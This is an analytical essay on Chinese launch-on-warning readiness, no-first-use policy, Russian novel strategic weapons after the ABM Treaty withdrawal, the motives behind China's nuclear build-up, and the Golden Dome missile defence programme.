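Launch on warning starts with infrared satellites detecting a missile launch. A US satellite first did this in May 1963, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. The US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) says that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert goes to a command centre within three to four minutes.

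Ground radars then confirm the attack and show roughly where the warheads will land. China's leaders have to decide whether to believe the warning and what to fire at. Their order must reach the missile crews over links that still work under attack, and the crews must be able to tell that it is genuine. Finally, the crews need missiles that are ready to fire with warheads already fitted, because the other steps are useless if the warheads are still in a depot when the alert arrives.

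The table shows the timing of these steps under two attacks, in minutes after the enemy's launch. It assumes China needs five minutes to send and carry out the order, and its missiles need two more to clear their silos.

| Event | ICBM from Montana to the Hami field | Submarine missile from the Philippine Sea to the Yulin field |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Alert reaches a command centre | 4 | 4 |
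| Radar detects the missile or its warhead | About 19 | About 3, if a coastal radar faces that way |
| Last moment to decide | 23 | 8 |
| Warhead lands | 30 | 15 |

In the ICBM attack, China's leaders have 19 minutes between the first alert and the deadline, but radar confirms the attack only four minutes before the deadline. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, quotes an estimate by Hans Kristensen that the leaders would have "a couple of minutes of deliberation". In the submarine attack, they have only four minutes in total. A missile aimed at Beijing could arrive even sooner, because the capital is closer to the sea than the silos are.

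### Satellites, radars and drills

China calls its warning satellites communications test satellites. The U.S. Department of Defense says China probably launched two more in 2024 and early 2025, from which Kristensen and colleagues infer a likely total of five. Cheng counted only three in December 2025. *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) still gave a range of three to five in September 2026.

The satellites' positions matter as much as their number. They orbit about 36,000 km above the equator and, according to Gorgoń, sit over the Indian Ocean, the South China Sea and the Pacific. Satellites in the first two positions cannot see a missile leave a silo in Montana because the curve of the Earth blocks their view. China may therefore depend on one or two satellites over the Pacific for early warning of an attack by US land-based missiles. The others are better placed to detect missiles launched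 from submarines in Asian waters or from India.

China has at least seven large ground-based warning radars at six sites, with a reported range of about 4,000 km. The sites include Korla in Xinjiang and Huanan in the far north-east. Russia may have helped with the wider system. In October 2019 Vladimir Putin said the two countries were working together on a Chinese early-warning network, although a senior Chinese diplomat said soon afterwards that he was unaware of the statement.

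The missiles are the easier part of launch on warning, because the solid-fuelled DF-31 family can launch quickly. The U.S. Department of Defense also treats the December 2024 salvo as evidence that China can fire several missiles from silos as fast as launch on warning would require.

Chinese missile troops also practise firing under time pressure. During an exercise in November 2021, a battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander ordered it to launch on the spot before the missile arrived, instead of evacuating, which was the standard response. Kristensen and colleagues think the exercise suggests that the Rocket Force is rehearsing launch on warning, but the Chinese report did not specify whether the battalion had a nuclear role, and a conventional missile unit has the same reason to fire before an enemy destroys it. The Pentagon says that the Rocket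 Force holds exercises that include warning of a nuclear strike and a launch in response, but it has published no details.

China's ICBM test over the Pacific in September 2024 is weaker evidence. Cheng reports a suggestion by the analyst Decker Eveleth that the test may have simulated a launch on warning. But China fired a single missile from a mobile launcher and told the United States in advance, so the test does little to show whether China could launch hundreds of silo missiles within minutes of a surprise alert.

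### From "moderate" alert to a launch order

China describes its peacetime readiness only in general terms. In April 2026 it submitted a report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the report as *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). According to the report, Chinese nuclear forces keep "a moderate level of alert" in normal circumstances. The Central Military Commission raises the level if China comes under nuclear threat, and China launches a counterstrike if it "suffers a nuclear attack". The report also lists strategic early warning and rapid response among the abilities China is improving, but does not explain how China would use them.

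Outside analysts have pieced together a six-stage sequence from Chinese military writings.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Standing war preparedness | Forces follow their day-to-day routine |
| 2. Class 3 preparations | Missile bases speed up launch preparations and tighten security |
| 3. Class 2 preparations | Bases, including their air-defence and ground crews, move to maximum readiness |
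| 4. Class 1 preparations | Designated base commanders receive authority to launch once a formal order arrives |
| 5. Preparatory order | Units receive timings and instructions, mobile launchers enter their launch sites and silo crews begin pre-launch work |
| 6. Formal order | The Central Military Commission authorises nuclear use |

This sequence suits a crisis that builds over days. A force at the first stage could not complete the remaining stages within half an hour, especially if its warheads were in storage. China could move its whole force through the stages as tension grew if it wanted to launch on warning only in a crisis, but to do so in peacetime it would have to keep some units permanently near the fourth stage with their warheads fitted.

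Kristensen and colleagues write that a "moderate" state of alert could mean that a few designated units have warheads on their missiles in peacetime, or that the warheads are stored nearby until the Central Military Commission releases them. The Pentagon reports that brigades take turns at "high alert duty", in which one battalion stands ready to launch quickly. Kristensen and colleagues point out that this duty doesn't require nuclear warheads on the missiles.

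### A launch-on-warning posture or a faster crisis response

The U.S. Department of Defense sees the satellites, radars, silos and exercises as parts of one plan. It says the loaded silos are "very likely intended to support" an early warning counterstrike, the Chinese term for launch on warning. It also says China "probably made progress" towards the capability in 2024 and will keep refining it for the rest of the decade. *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders, 2025) judges that China already has the sensors, alert forces and command system for a rudimentary version, but that its military does not appear to have adopted the posture yet.

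Other analysts see less of a break with the past. Fravel, Hiim and Trøan studied Chinese-language debates for *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023) and found limited evidence that China's nuclear strategy had changed. They think China is changing its forces to make sure it can still retaliate. Kristensen and colleagues think the new equipment could just as well help China disperse its forces in a crisis and launch quickly if necessary, without firing on warning. They add that China has long planned to arm its DF-5s and mobile missiles in a crisis and fire them before an attacker could destroy them.

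China could also use warning satellites to move nuclear weapons out of danger and guide future missile defences, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But these uses explain the satellites better than the silos, because missiles in silos can't be moved to safety when an alert arrives, as truck-mounted missiles can. In August 2020, the Carnegie Endowment also argued that launch on warning would add little to China's deterrent, since its mobile missiles and submarines were increasingly able to survive an attack. Outsiders had not yet discovered the silo fields, which gave China far more missiles that could be destroyed if it waited to launch.

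China probably wants to be able to fire its silo missiles on warning, as the Pentagon says, but sceptics are probably right that it does not yet keep most of them ready to do so in peacetime. The strongest evidence for the sceptics' view is that China still seems to store nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles. If it began to keep armed missiles in the desert silos all year round, it would be much harder to argue that China would ready them only in a crisis. Commercial satellites might miss that change because they cannot see inside a closed silo.

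Chinese military texts do not settle whether China is moving towards launch on warning. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the Academy of Military Science, described launching after China had confirmed an enemy nuclear launch but before the warheads exploded. A 2020 book with the same title omitted this passage but stressed high alert and rapid response. Cheng takes the omission to mean that China wants the faster response without committing itself to fire before the first explosion. That is a lot to infer from a missing passage, especially since the 2020 book came from a different institution, the National Defence University.

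### Whether it breaks the no-first-use pledge

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. The 2013 text argues that launch on warning keeps this promise, because the enemy has already fired. But in October 2019 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said the practice was incompatible with no first use and called on all nuclear states to give it up, according to *China Rejects Policy of Nuclear Launch on Warning of an Incoming Attack* (Kulacki, 2019). China has not publicly reconciled the two positions.

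Whether launch on warning would break China's no-first-use pledge depends on whether the warning is correct. If enemy nuclear missiles are on their way, most people would accept that the enemy used nuclear weapons first, even if China's missiles exploded first. If China's sensors give a false warning, China would start a nuclear war while believing that it was keeping its word. China could not break the pledge in this way under delayed retaliation.

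China could also misread a correct warning, because the incoming missile may carry a conventional warhead. The United States once planned to put conventional warheads on some of its submarine-launched missiles but, according to the Carnegie Endowment, dropped the idea to avoid this confusion. If a state attacked Chinese silos with conventional ballistic missiles, launching on warning would make China the first to use nuclear weapons.

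Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in April 2021 that putting some Chinese ICBMs on launch on warning called China's no-first-use pledge into question (Responsible Statecraft, 2022). This is weak evidence of a plan to strike first, because a state that intended to fire first would have much less need for satellites to tell it that an enemy had fired.

There are better reasons to doubt that China's no-first-use pledge is absolute. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have said in private that China might use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked its nuclear forces with conventional ones. A 2004 Chinese military textbook lists situations in which China might lower its nuclear threshold, including conventional attacks on nuclear facilities and major cities. The textbook also upholds no first use, so Cheng reads the passage as support for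 making nuclear threats in a conventional war, which China might consider compatible with the pledge as long as it did not launch nuclear weapons.

Some Chinese analysts want to drop the no-first-use pledge altogether, arguing that it has not improved China's security and would leave the country passive in a war over Taiwan. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired general who supports the pledge, says they are a minority. When a 2013 defence white paper left the pledge out, foreign analysts wondered whether China had abandoned it, but white papers in 2019 and 2025 repeated it in full. Chinese missile exercises also reportedly begin with an enemy nuclear strike, with crews operating under simulated radioactive contamination. Cheng concludes that China still follows the policy, but that its leaders would probably consider abandoning it if the regime's survival were at stake. Outside evidence cannot show what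 they would do then.

### The false alarm of June 1980

On 3 June 1980, screens at the headquarters of US Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and a few seconds later many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Duty officers then checked with the command that ran the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. A 46-cent computer chip had failed in the equipment that passed warnings on to command posts. This equipment constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the faulty chip had started replacing zeros with twos. The chip caused another false alarm three days later.

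The officers could dismiss the alarm because they could check the sensors separately. US procedures make this check a rule by requiring two different kinds of sensor, normally infrared satellites and radars, to confirm an attack. If each kind produced one ten-minute false alarm a year, and the causes were unrelated, the two alarms would overlap only about once in 26,000 years. The rule offers much less protection when operators misunderstand the purpose of a real rocket, since both satellites and radars can detect it.

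China has both kinds of sensor, but outsiders don't know whether it requires both to agree. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably does not. They found that Chinese technical papers concentrate on merging data from many sensors into a single assessment, sometimes using AI. Merging speeds up detection and reduces random errors, but it can also make it harder to trace an alarm to the sensor that caused it. Tracing the alarm in this way exposed the mistake in June 1980.

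Richter and Tom also describe a culture that values speed. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, while American military analysts worried more about false alarms. A director at a Rocket Force research academy received praise for removing security measures that slowed the command system. But some Chinese experts have openly discussed the 1980 and 1983 false alarms and argued against automatic retaliation. Launch procedures are secret and unlikely to appear in engineering journals, so the absence of a two-sensor rule from these papers is only modest evidence that China lacks one.

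Such a rule would also use up much of the time available for launch on warning. In the ICBM example, waiting for radar takes 15 of the 19 minutes between the first alert and the deadline. China's leaders could use those minutes to talk to commanders or call Washington, but they could not be sure an attack was coming until the radar data arrived. If they acted on the satellites alone, they would have more time to launch their missiles but would be more likely to launch by mistake.

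China could reduce the danger by allowing launch on warning only in a crisis. A false alarm in peacetime would then do little harm, because most missiles would have no warheads. But in a crisis, leaders are more likely to believe an alarm, and an enemy may be interfering with their sensors. If a warning satellite over the Pacific stopped transmitting during a war over Taiwan, Chinese leaders would have only minutes to work out whether the cause was a technical fault, a US attempt to protect its conventional forces, or the start of a nuclear attack.

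## How far US forces explain the two build-ups

China's silos, warning satellites and launch drills make sense if its leaders fear losing their missiles to a US first strike, but also if they want the prestige of a large arsenal or more freedom to act against Taiwan. Russia's new weapons can also be explained in several ways. Because one missile can serve several purposes, evidence is useful only if it fits one explanation and not the others.

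| Explanation | When the programme should begin | Weapons it should favour | Size of the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to US forces | After US defences or counterforce improve, or seem about to | Weapons that survive an attack or get past defences | Enough for the survivors to get through, after which growth stops |
| Industry and inherited projects | When money or a political patron appears | Designs that already exist on paper | Small or irregular batches |
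| Status and parity | When the country grows richer or feels slighted | Record-breaking weapons, or the types its rivals own | Close to the US total |
| Coercion | Before an expected confrontation | Regional and low-yield weapons, backed by a secure long-range force | A secure second strike plus regional weapons |

Timing is a weak test of the first explanation, because a new missile can take twenty years to develop and governments react to forces they expect as well as those that already exist. The size of a build-up and the choice of weapons are often more informative.

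### Putin's two accounts of the ABM withdrawal

Putin said in 2018 that Russia had needed new weapons because the United States left the ABM Treaty. But on 13 December 2001, when George W. Bush announced the withdrawal and said that America needed to move beyond the treaty (*Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush, 2001), Putin called the decision a mistake but said "with full certainty" that it did not threaten Russia's security (*Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin, 2001). He also proposed that both countries cut their strategic warheads to between 1,500 and 2,200. The White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001) welcomed Putin's statement and agreed with it.

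Putin's calm 2001 statement is poor evidence of what Russian planners believed, although taken literally it undermines the 2018 one. He had reasons to sound calm, having just sided with the United States against terrorism. An analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US arms move could spark political fallout for Putin* said this was a radical break with his own elite, many of whom opposed it. Admitting that Washington had just endangered Russia would have proved his critics right. Arms Control Association's *Russia Sends Conflicting Messages on Missile Defenses* (2001) also describes Russian officials giving contradictory accounts that September of what a US withdrawal would mean.

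Putin gave the 2018 speech less than three weeks before a presidential election, and in RUSI's *'Now you will listen'* (2018) the British analyst Malcolm Chalmers calls it an election speech. Chalmers also notes that each side had been able to overwhelm the other's defences for decades. TASS's *Putin points to failure of West’s arms race policy* (2018) reports that Putin also told countries that had spent 15 years "seeking advantages over Russia" and imposing sanctions that they had failed to hold it back. Sanctions have nothing to do with interceptors, so he seems to have been presenting the weapons partly as proof of Russia's standing.

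The two statements can both be sincere if the first was about the defences that existed then and the second about those Russia expected. Putin's later accounts are harder to defend. TASS's *Work on Avangard complex comparable to USSR nuclear project* reports that in September 2020 he told the designer Gerbert Yefremov, whom he credited with the idea behind Avangard, that the withdrawal had forced Russia to start developing hypersonic weapons. But Yefremov had told TASS that the work began in 1985, and CSIS writes that his design bureau reportedly revived it in the mid-1990s. TASS's *Arms race underway after US withdrawal from Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, says Putin* reports that in October 2021 he recalled urging the United States in 2003 not to leave the treaty, although it had ended in June 2002.

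So the withdrawal did not start the Avangard project, though it may have kept it funded. Avangard's Soviet origin does not make it independent of US forces either, since Yefremov said that Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative had alarmed Soviet leaders. He also said that defences are destabilising when they need to stop only the few missiles that survive a first strike.

### Five Russian weapons compared

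The most systematic study of Russia's motives is a 2021 article in *Nonproliferation Review* by Hanna Notte, Sarah Bidgood, Nikolai Sokov and two colleagues. Alvira (2022) summarises it in *Russia's novel strategic weapons*. Notte and her colleagues compared Avangard, Burevestnik, Poseidon, Kinzhal and Tsirkon by asking which threat each weapon answered, who backed it, what earlier research it used, and what helped or delayed it. They traced each weapon's development stage by stage, using Russian-language sources, declassified intelligence documents and commercial satellite images. They left out Sarmat because a heavy ICBM is not novel.

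Notte and colleagues found that all five weapons began as responses to external threats. Russia began developing Avangard and Burevestnik in response to US missile defence, and Kinzhal and Tsirkon in response to the American lead in conventional precision weapons. Poseidon may have begun as a way to discourage the United States from building more defences, but Russia now describes it as a multipurpose weapon that could also attack ships and submarines.

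Internal factors influenced how far and how fast each project went. Most of the weapons build on unfinished Soviet projects. Avangard descends from Albatross, Burevestnik from Soviet research on nuclear engines for aircraft and cruise missiles, and Poseidon resembles a giant nuclear torpedo that the physicist Andrei Sakharov proposed. Notte and colleagues suggest that Russia may have wanted to recover what it had already spent, and that it expected its industry to benefit. Projects also moved faster when design bureaus cooperated.

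The study covers only five weapons that survived long enough to become famous. It would miss a Soviet idea that answered the same American threat but lacked a patron, so it probably understates how much industry decides. Its finding that Russian bureaus responded to the problem US forces created with whatever designs they had is still persuasive. It explains why Russia ended up with a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which few planners starting from scratch would have chosen. Chatham House, a London research institute, adds that some Russian innovation is experimental and has little to do with outmatching the West.

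The type of weapon does not show whether Russia wants it only for retaliation. A glider that can get past interceptors after an American attack could also do so if Russia struck first. *Russian Novel Nuclear Weapons and War-Fighting Capabilities* examines the same five systems as tools for fighting a war.

### Parity and prestige in Russia

Russia has added new kinds of weapon without greatly enlarging its force. It accepted the New START limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, near the bottom of the range Putin had proposed in 2001. Russia's wish to match the United States explains that total better than US missile defence does, because Russia could overwhelm the 44 US interceptors with a much smaller force. Avangard, the one new intercontinental weapon that Russia has certainly deployed, accounts for less than 1% of its deployed strategic warheads.

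Prestige explains the films, the premature announcements and the record distances. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* argues that Russia used such displays to frighten Western governments out of arming Ukraine, and that by late 2025 they were mainly exposing the gap between Russia's propaganda and its capabilities. But if Russian media are right that Burevestnik's development began in 2001, Russia kept it quiet for about 17 years, when it could bring no prestige. Prestige therefore probably influenced the publicity more than the decision to develop the weapon. Neither prestige nor US forces are needed to explain Sarmat, since Russia would have had to replace the Voevoda anyway.

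### Six explanations for China's force

China has never officially explained its build-up, as CSIS's *China’s Expanding Nuclear Capabilities* points out. *Discerning the Drivers of China’s Nuclear Force Development* (Logan and Saunders, 2023) sets out six possible motives, predicts the forces and policies each would produce, and compares these predictions with Chinese writings and open-source data.

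| Model | What China wants | Support found |
|---|---|---|
| Secure second strike | Certain retaliation despite better US weapons and defences | Strong |
| Nuclear shield | The same, plus freedom to act in a regional war, above all over Taiwan | Strong |
| Great-power status | A force like those of the United States and Russia | Strong |
| Bureaucratic politics | No single aim, since the force results from bargaining among institutions | Weak |
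| Theatre deterrence | The ability to fight or deter a limited regional nuclear war | Least |
| Nuclear superiority | Dominance over other nuclear states, regionally or globally | Least |

Three models received strong support because they predict similar forces, with more missiles, more warheads and better survivability. Specialists disagree mainly about which of the three models matters most.

Zhang explains China's build-up as an effort to secure a second strike, and argues that China has always designed its force around the country its leaders considered the main threat. The missile plan of 1965, when China faced both superpowers, assigned targets to each new missile. The shortest-range missile was meant for the Soviet Far East and US bases in South Korea and Taiwan, the next for Soviet cities and US bases in Japan and the Philippines, the third for Moscow and Guam, and the last for the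 continental United States. After the border clashes of 1969, China rushed the warhead for one of these missiles into production before testing it. Zhang writes that Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011 and set the scale of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16, chiefly because it worried that US counterforce and missile defence would leave it too few weapons to retaliate.

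The best support for Zhang's argument is the halt of the 1980s, because a country seeking status would have had no reason to stop once it could hit Soviet cities. The argument also explains why China reacted so little when the United States left the ABM Treaty, since the United States was not yet its main adversary. But if Zhang is right, American weapons did not cause the build-up on their own. Interceptors had been in Alaska since 2004, and China built up only after its view of the United States changed.

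*China's misunderstood nuclear expansion* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) argues that US strategy is contributing to the growth of the Chinese arsenal. Fravel and colleagues describe an "entangled" security dilemma. In a security dilemma, each side arms to protect itself and so frightens the other. In an entangled one, conventional forces also raise fears about nuclear weapons. Chinese strategists think that American conventional weapons could destroy Chinese nuclear missiles. They also worry that the United States might turn to limited nuclear strikes as the conventional balance in Asia moves in China's favour. This would explain why China could feel less secure while its army and navy were growing stronger.

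Chinese sources raised these worries before the silo fields were reported, so the worries cannot have been invented afterwards as an excuse for them. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, from 2019, found that Chinese sources named US conventional strike weapons and missile defences, along with India's nuclear modernisation, as threats that might lead China to reconsider its policy.

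### Zhao's case for politics

Tong Zhao, a Carnegie Endowment researcher who used to work in Beijing, argues in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) that US forces are not the main cause of China's build-up. Zhao notes that US weapons improved gradually and fairly openly for decades. China did not expand its force much after Reagan announced his missile defence plan in 1983 or after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended in 2002, yet it later started three silo fields at once. Zhao also considers silos a poor answer to missile defence, because decoys, manoeuvring warheads or launches from unexpected directions, the kind of options Russia chose, would cost less.

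Zhao prefers the explanation that Xi sees nuclear weapons as a "strategic counterbalance". On this view, a strong arsenal would change how Washington judges the balance of power and lead it to stop trying to contain China and accept its rise. In 2012 Xi told missile force officers to build a "powerful" force, a word earlier leaders rarely used for it. He raised the force to a full military service at the end of 2015 and told it in 2016 to speed up its development. Zhao writes that Xi had also praised Russia for putting nuclear weapons first when its economy was weak.

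Status alone cannot explain why the silos appeared in 2020, because that motive had been present for fifty years. Zhao shows that Mao, Deng Xiaoping, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao all linked nuclear weapons to China's standing, yet the force stayed small under each of them. The new element in Zhao's account is Xi's expectation of American hostility. Zhao and Zhang both trace the build-up to a changed view of the United States and to decisions around 2015–16.

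The dates help rule out some other explanations. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had banned certain land-based missiles, in August 2019, and first used a ship's interceptor against an ICBM-class target in November 2020. If China had settled the scale of its force by 2016, neither event can have caused that decision. The ship test also came after work on the silos began in March 2020. Xi's order to "accelerate" the building of strategic forces came in March 2021, a year too late to explain the three silo fields, though it may have affected what followed.

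Zhao's argument about silos is right if China is worried only about missile defence, but weaker if it fears a first strike followed by missile defence. Silos use up an attacker's warheads, which decoys cannot do, and Zhao accepts that silos may help against a disarming strike. Russia is also an imperfect comparison, because it already had enough missiles and a treaty limited how many it could deploy.

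Zhao adds that many Chinese experts neither expected the build-up nor understood its military purpose, and that senior ones had recently called the existing deterrent largely credible. This is good evidence that the order came from the top, but weaker evidence of why, because Xi had sidelined these experts and might have been acting on military advice they never saw. The military gained freedom from outside scrutiny at the same time, so bureaucratic politics may deserve more weight than Logan and Saunders could give it from open sources. Hesser, in *A Dragon in Sheep's Clothing*, offers another variant, in which China fears falling behind technologically and copies what great powers normally own.

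*Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) puts more emphasis on mutual misreading. Chinese analysts believe Washington wants to be able to win a nuclear war, and they see proof of this in its official policy of damage limitation and in the American scholarly debate about whether it could disarm its rivals. China is therefore reacting partly to the academic literature on counterforce. American officials see damage limitation as simple prudence and expect China to use nuclear threats if it is losing a conventional war.

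### How many warheads a second strike needs

The secure second-strike model predicts that growth will stop once retaliation is assured, so its supporters should be able to say at roughly how many warheads. The table gives the number China would need before the attack for ten to reach American cities, which is Glaser and Fetter's lower threshold. The figures are based on the same assumptions as before, that 80% of surviving missiles work and that each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting.

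| Share surviving a first strike | No interceptors | 44 interceptors | 88 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63 | 175 | 263 |
| 10% | 125 | 350 | 525 |
| 5% | 250 | 700 | 1,050 |

For example, to get ten warheads past 44 interceptors, 28 must reach the defences, so 35 must survive a US first strike. If only 5% survive, China must start with 700 warheads that can reach the United States. About 480 of China's 620 warheads are on long-range missiles or submarines, and some of the submarine missiles cannot reach most American cities.

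If a cautious Chinese planner assumed that 5% of warheads would survive and that US defences would double, he could therefore justify today's force, and even 1,000 warheads, without seeking superiority. A purely defensive motive would be hard to reconcile with a force well above 1,000, unless US defences grow a great deal or China expects almost nothing to survive. The same table shows that China's force fell far short of the cautious requirement for about 15 years after the first interceptors arrived. Its leaders tolerated the shortfall, which counts against a purely technical explanation of the build-up's timing.

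China's capacity to make bomb material does not determine how large its nuclear force will be, because its enrichment plants could supply a force of almost any size. Zhang (2026), in *China’s Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, estimates that enrichment capacity has roughly doubled since 2020, to 15.4 million separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, and attributes this partly to the weapons programme. Most of the plants' output goes to power stations. A kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes about 200 units. If each warhead used 20 kg, the 380 extra warheads that would bring China to 1,000 would need 1.5 million units, a tenth of one year's capacity.

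### The case for parity or coercion

American officials often attribute a more ambitious aim to China. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) collects several examples. In October 2025 Donald Trump told American generals China would be equal in nuclear weapons within five years. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said China was pursuing an arsenal close to those of the United States and Russia.

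The growth rate does not support Trump's forecast. EurAsian Times' *Beijing Conducts ‘Largest Nuclear Expansion In Chinese History’* puts the American stockpile at around 3,750 warheads. To match it in five years, China would have to add more than 600 a year, over six times its fastest recent pace. At 95 a year it would need about 33 years. Matching only the 1,550 warheads that New START allowed the United States to deploy would take about ten years at that pace, and even this comparison favours China because it counts China's stored weapons but not America's. These figures do not rule out that China is seeking parity, but its build-up is too slow to be called a sprint, especially since growth slowed in 2024 and 2025.

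Superiority is even less plausible. Attacking the roughly 450 American missile silos with two warheads each would take 900 warheads, more than China has, and would leave the submarines at sea untouched.

The claim that China wants means of coercion is more serious. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Pentagon's latest assessment discusses Chinese nuclear threats meant to keep American forces out of a war over Taiwan. Ellis's *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China* (2025) connects the build-up to Beijing's refusal to renounce force against the island. *Raising the minimum*, published by Defense Priorities, a Washington institute that favours military restraint, also connects the build-up to Taiwan, but argues that China wants a secure second strike so that the United States cannot coerce it over the island.

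China's missiles do not show which aim it has, because both aims require the same force. If the United States can no longer disarm China, it loses a means of pressuring China, which can then also take greater risks with its conventional forces. China's conduct is a better guide to its aims. CEPA, a US institute that studies transatlantic security, finds no substantial evidence that China is about to make nuclear weapons its main means of coercion in conventional conflicts, and says China has kept its distance from Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine. This is only partly reassuring, because China has not yet been in a major crisis with its larger force.

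Low-yield weapons would be stronger evidence that China has aims beyond retaliation. A small warhead for use near Taiwan adds nothing to retaliation against American cities, and commanders might want to use it early in a war, which is hard to reconcile with China's policy of no first use. Logan and Saunders write that deploying such weapons would signal a significant shift in Chinese thinking. The Pentagon thinks the missile on China's H-6N bomber would suit a low-yield warhead, but nobody has shown that one exists. China's main regional nuclear missile, the DF-26, can reach Guam. Kristensen and colleagues assign it about 100 warheads with an estimated yield of 425 kilotons, the same as for the long-range DF-31. These regional weapons, about a sixth of the stockpile, are hard to explain if China's force is designed solely to threaten the United States, although they could also deter India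 or strike American bases in retaliation. The new multi-megaton warhead for the DF-5 suggests a focus on retaliation, because it is well suited to threatening cities and far too destructive for a limited strike near Taiwan.

On balance, China built the kind of force it did because it feared losing its ability to launch a second strike, and the timing reflects a change in how it viewed the United States. There is good evidence that status was also a motive, but most of it comes from speeches, and a desire for status does not predict how many warheads China would build. The official American view would become more plausible if China began a programme to deploy low-yield weapons, or if its arsenal grew far beyond 1,000 warheads while US defences stayed small.

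### How much leaders' statements prove

Leaders tailor their explanations of weapons to particular audiences, as Putin did in 2001 and 2018, and can make claims that nobody can test. In November 2025 China's government said it kept its forces at the minimum level that national security requires, but it has never said what that level is, so an arsenal of any size would fit the claim. Chinese state media at first dismissed the silos as windmills. Zhao thinks that if American weapons were the main cause, Beijing would have blamed them openly. But a government that feared an attack on half-finished silos would also have reason to keep quiet.

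American officials also have interests that may bias their statements. Those who want money for missiles and interceptors benefit from an alarming account of China, and in December 2001 the Bush administration had an interest in playing down the drawbacks of its decision to withdraw from the ABM Treaty. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, dismissed fears of an arms race with Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association.

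What leaders tell their own forces before the public knows of a programme deserves more weight than their public statements. Xi's remarks to missile officers in 2012 are an example, but outsiders know of them through a 2014 article by a professor at a military college, and commanders everywhere tell soldiers that their work is vital. Expensive choices are better evidence than either kind of statement. China placed its silos far inland, beyond the range of conventional cruise missiles, and Russia spent a quarter of a century on a reactor small enough for a cruise missile. Both choices are hard to explain without some fear of what the United States could do.

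### If the ABM Treaty had survived

The ABM Treaty might have survived in an amended form. Putin told the Financial Times in December 2001 that Russia had been ready to be flexible but that "nothing specific was given to us", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Takes High Road Over ABM Pact Withdrawal*. A Russian account of the talks, published in POGO's *Withdrawal of United States from ABM Treaty*, says that Moscow asked to see American plans so it could work out how to modify the treaty, while Washington wanted both countries to withdraw together. Both accounts come from the Russian side, which had an interest in seeming reasonable.

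An amended Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty could have allowed something like the present US defence. The original already permitted more than 44 interceptors, though not in Alaska, on ships or in space. Russia's main loss when the United States withdrew in 2002 was the assurance that US defences would stay limited.

With that assurance, Russia would still have had to replace its old heavy missiles, and it would probably still have built Kinzhal and Tsirkon to counter conventional weapons. Avangard might have remained a test programme, as it had been in the 1990s. A lasting treaty would have removed Putin's most useful grievance and the best justification for Burevestnik and Poseidon, though Russian design bureaus have kept ideas alive for decades without a justification.

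China was never a party to the treaty, which did not limit the accuracy of American warheads or the satellites that search for mobile missiles. Both would have kept improving, and the rivalry that Beijing perceived after 2011 would very probably have continued. But if China sizes its force by the logic of the table, it would have needed far fewer warheads had the United States built no national missile defence. A planner who expects 5% of his warheads to survive needs 250 if the United States has no interceptors and 700 if it has 44. Without that defence, China would probably still have built more missiles, and perhaps silos, but it would have had much less reason to aim for 1,000 warheads.

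## Golden Dome and the end of New START limits

Since the ABM Treaty ended, the 44 interceptors in Alaska and California have been the only fixed US defence against ICBMs. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a far larger one, soon named Golden Dome. New START, the last legal limit on the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia deploy, expired in February 2026. Without that limit, Russia can answer a bigger defence with more warheads, and the United States can aim more warheads at China's silos.

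### From an order to contracts

Trump's order called for a defence against every kind of missile attack, whether from Russia, China or smaller states, with layers on land, at sea and in space. The most ambitious layer is space-based interceptors, satellites that would ram a missile while its engines burn, before it can release warheads or decoys. Lamb and Grego (2026) point out in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that the order also demands better means of destroying missiles before launch. It therefore pairs missile defence with counterforce, the combination that most threatens a small retaliatory force.

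In May 2025 Trump put Golden Dome's cost at $175 billion and promised a success rate "very close to 100 percent", according to 404 Media's *Scientists Explain Why Trump's $175 Billion Golden Dome Is a Fantasy*. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, described a narrower aim on 17 September 2026, giving priority to stopping "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". Decapitation means a surprise strike on a country's leaders. A first stage, due by 2028, would link existing weapons and sensors for this purpose. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

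Protecting leaders from a surprise strike does not necessarily threaten Russia's deterrent. The ABM Treaty let each side defend its capital because a surviving government could still order retaliation, and its other cities would remain exposed to attack. But Guetlein set priorities without limiting the programme's scope, and its mandate is still the executive order that covers Russia and China.

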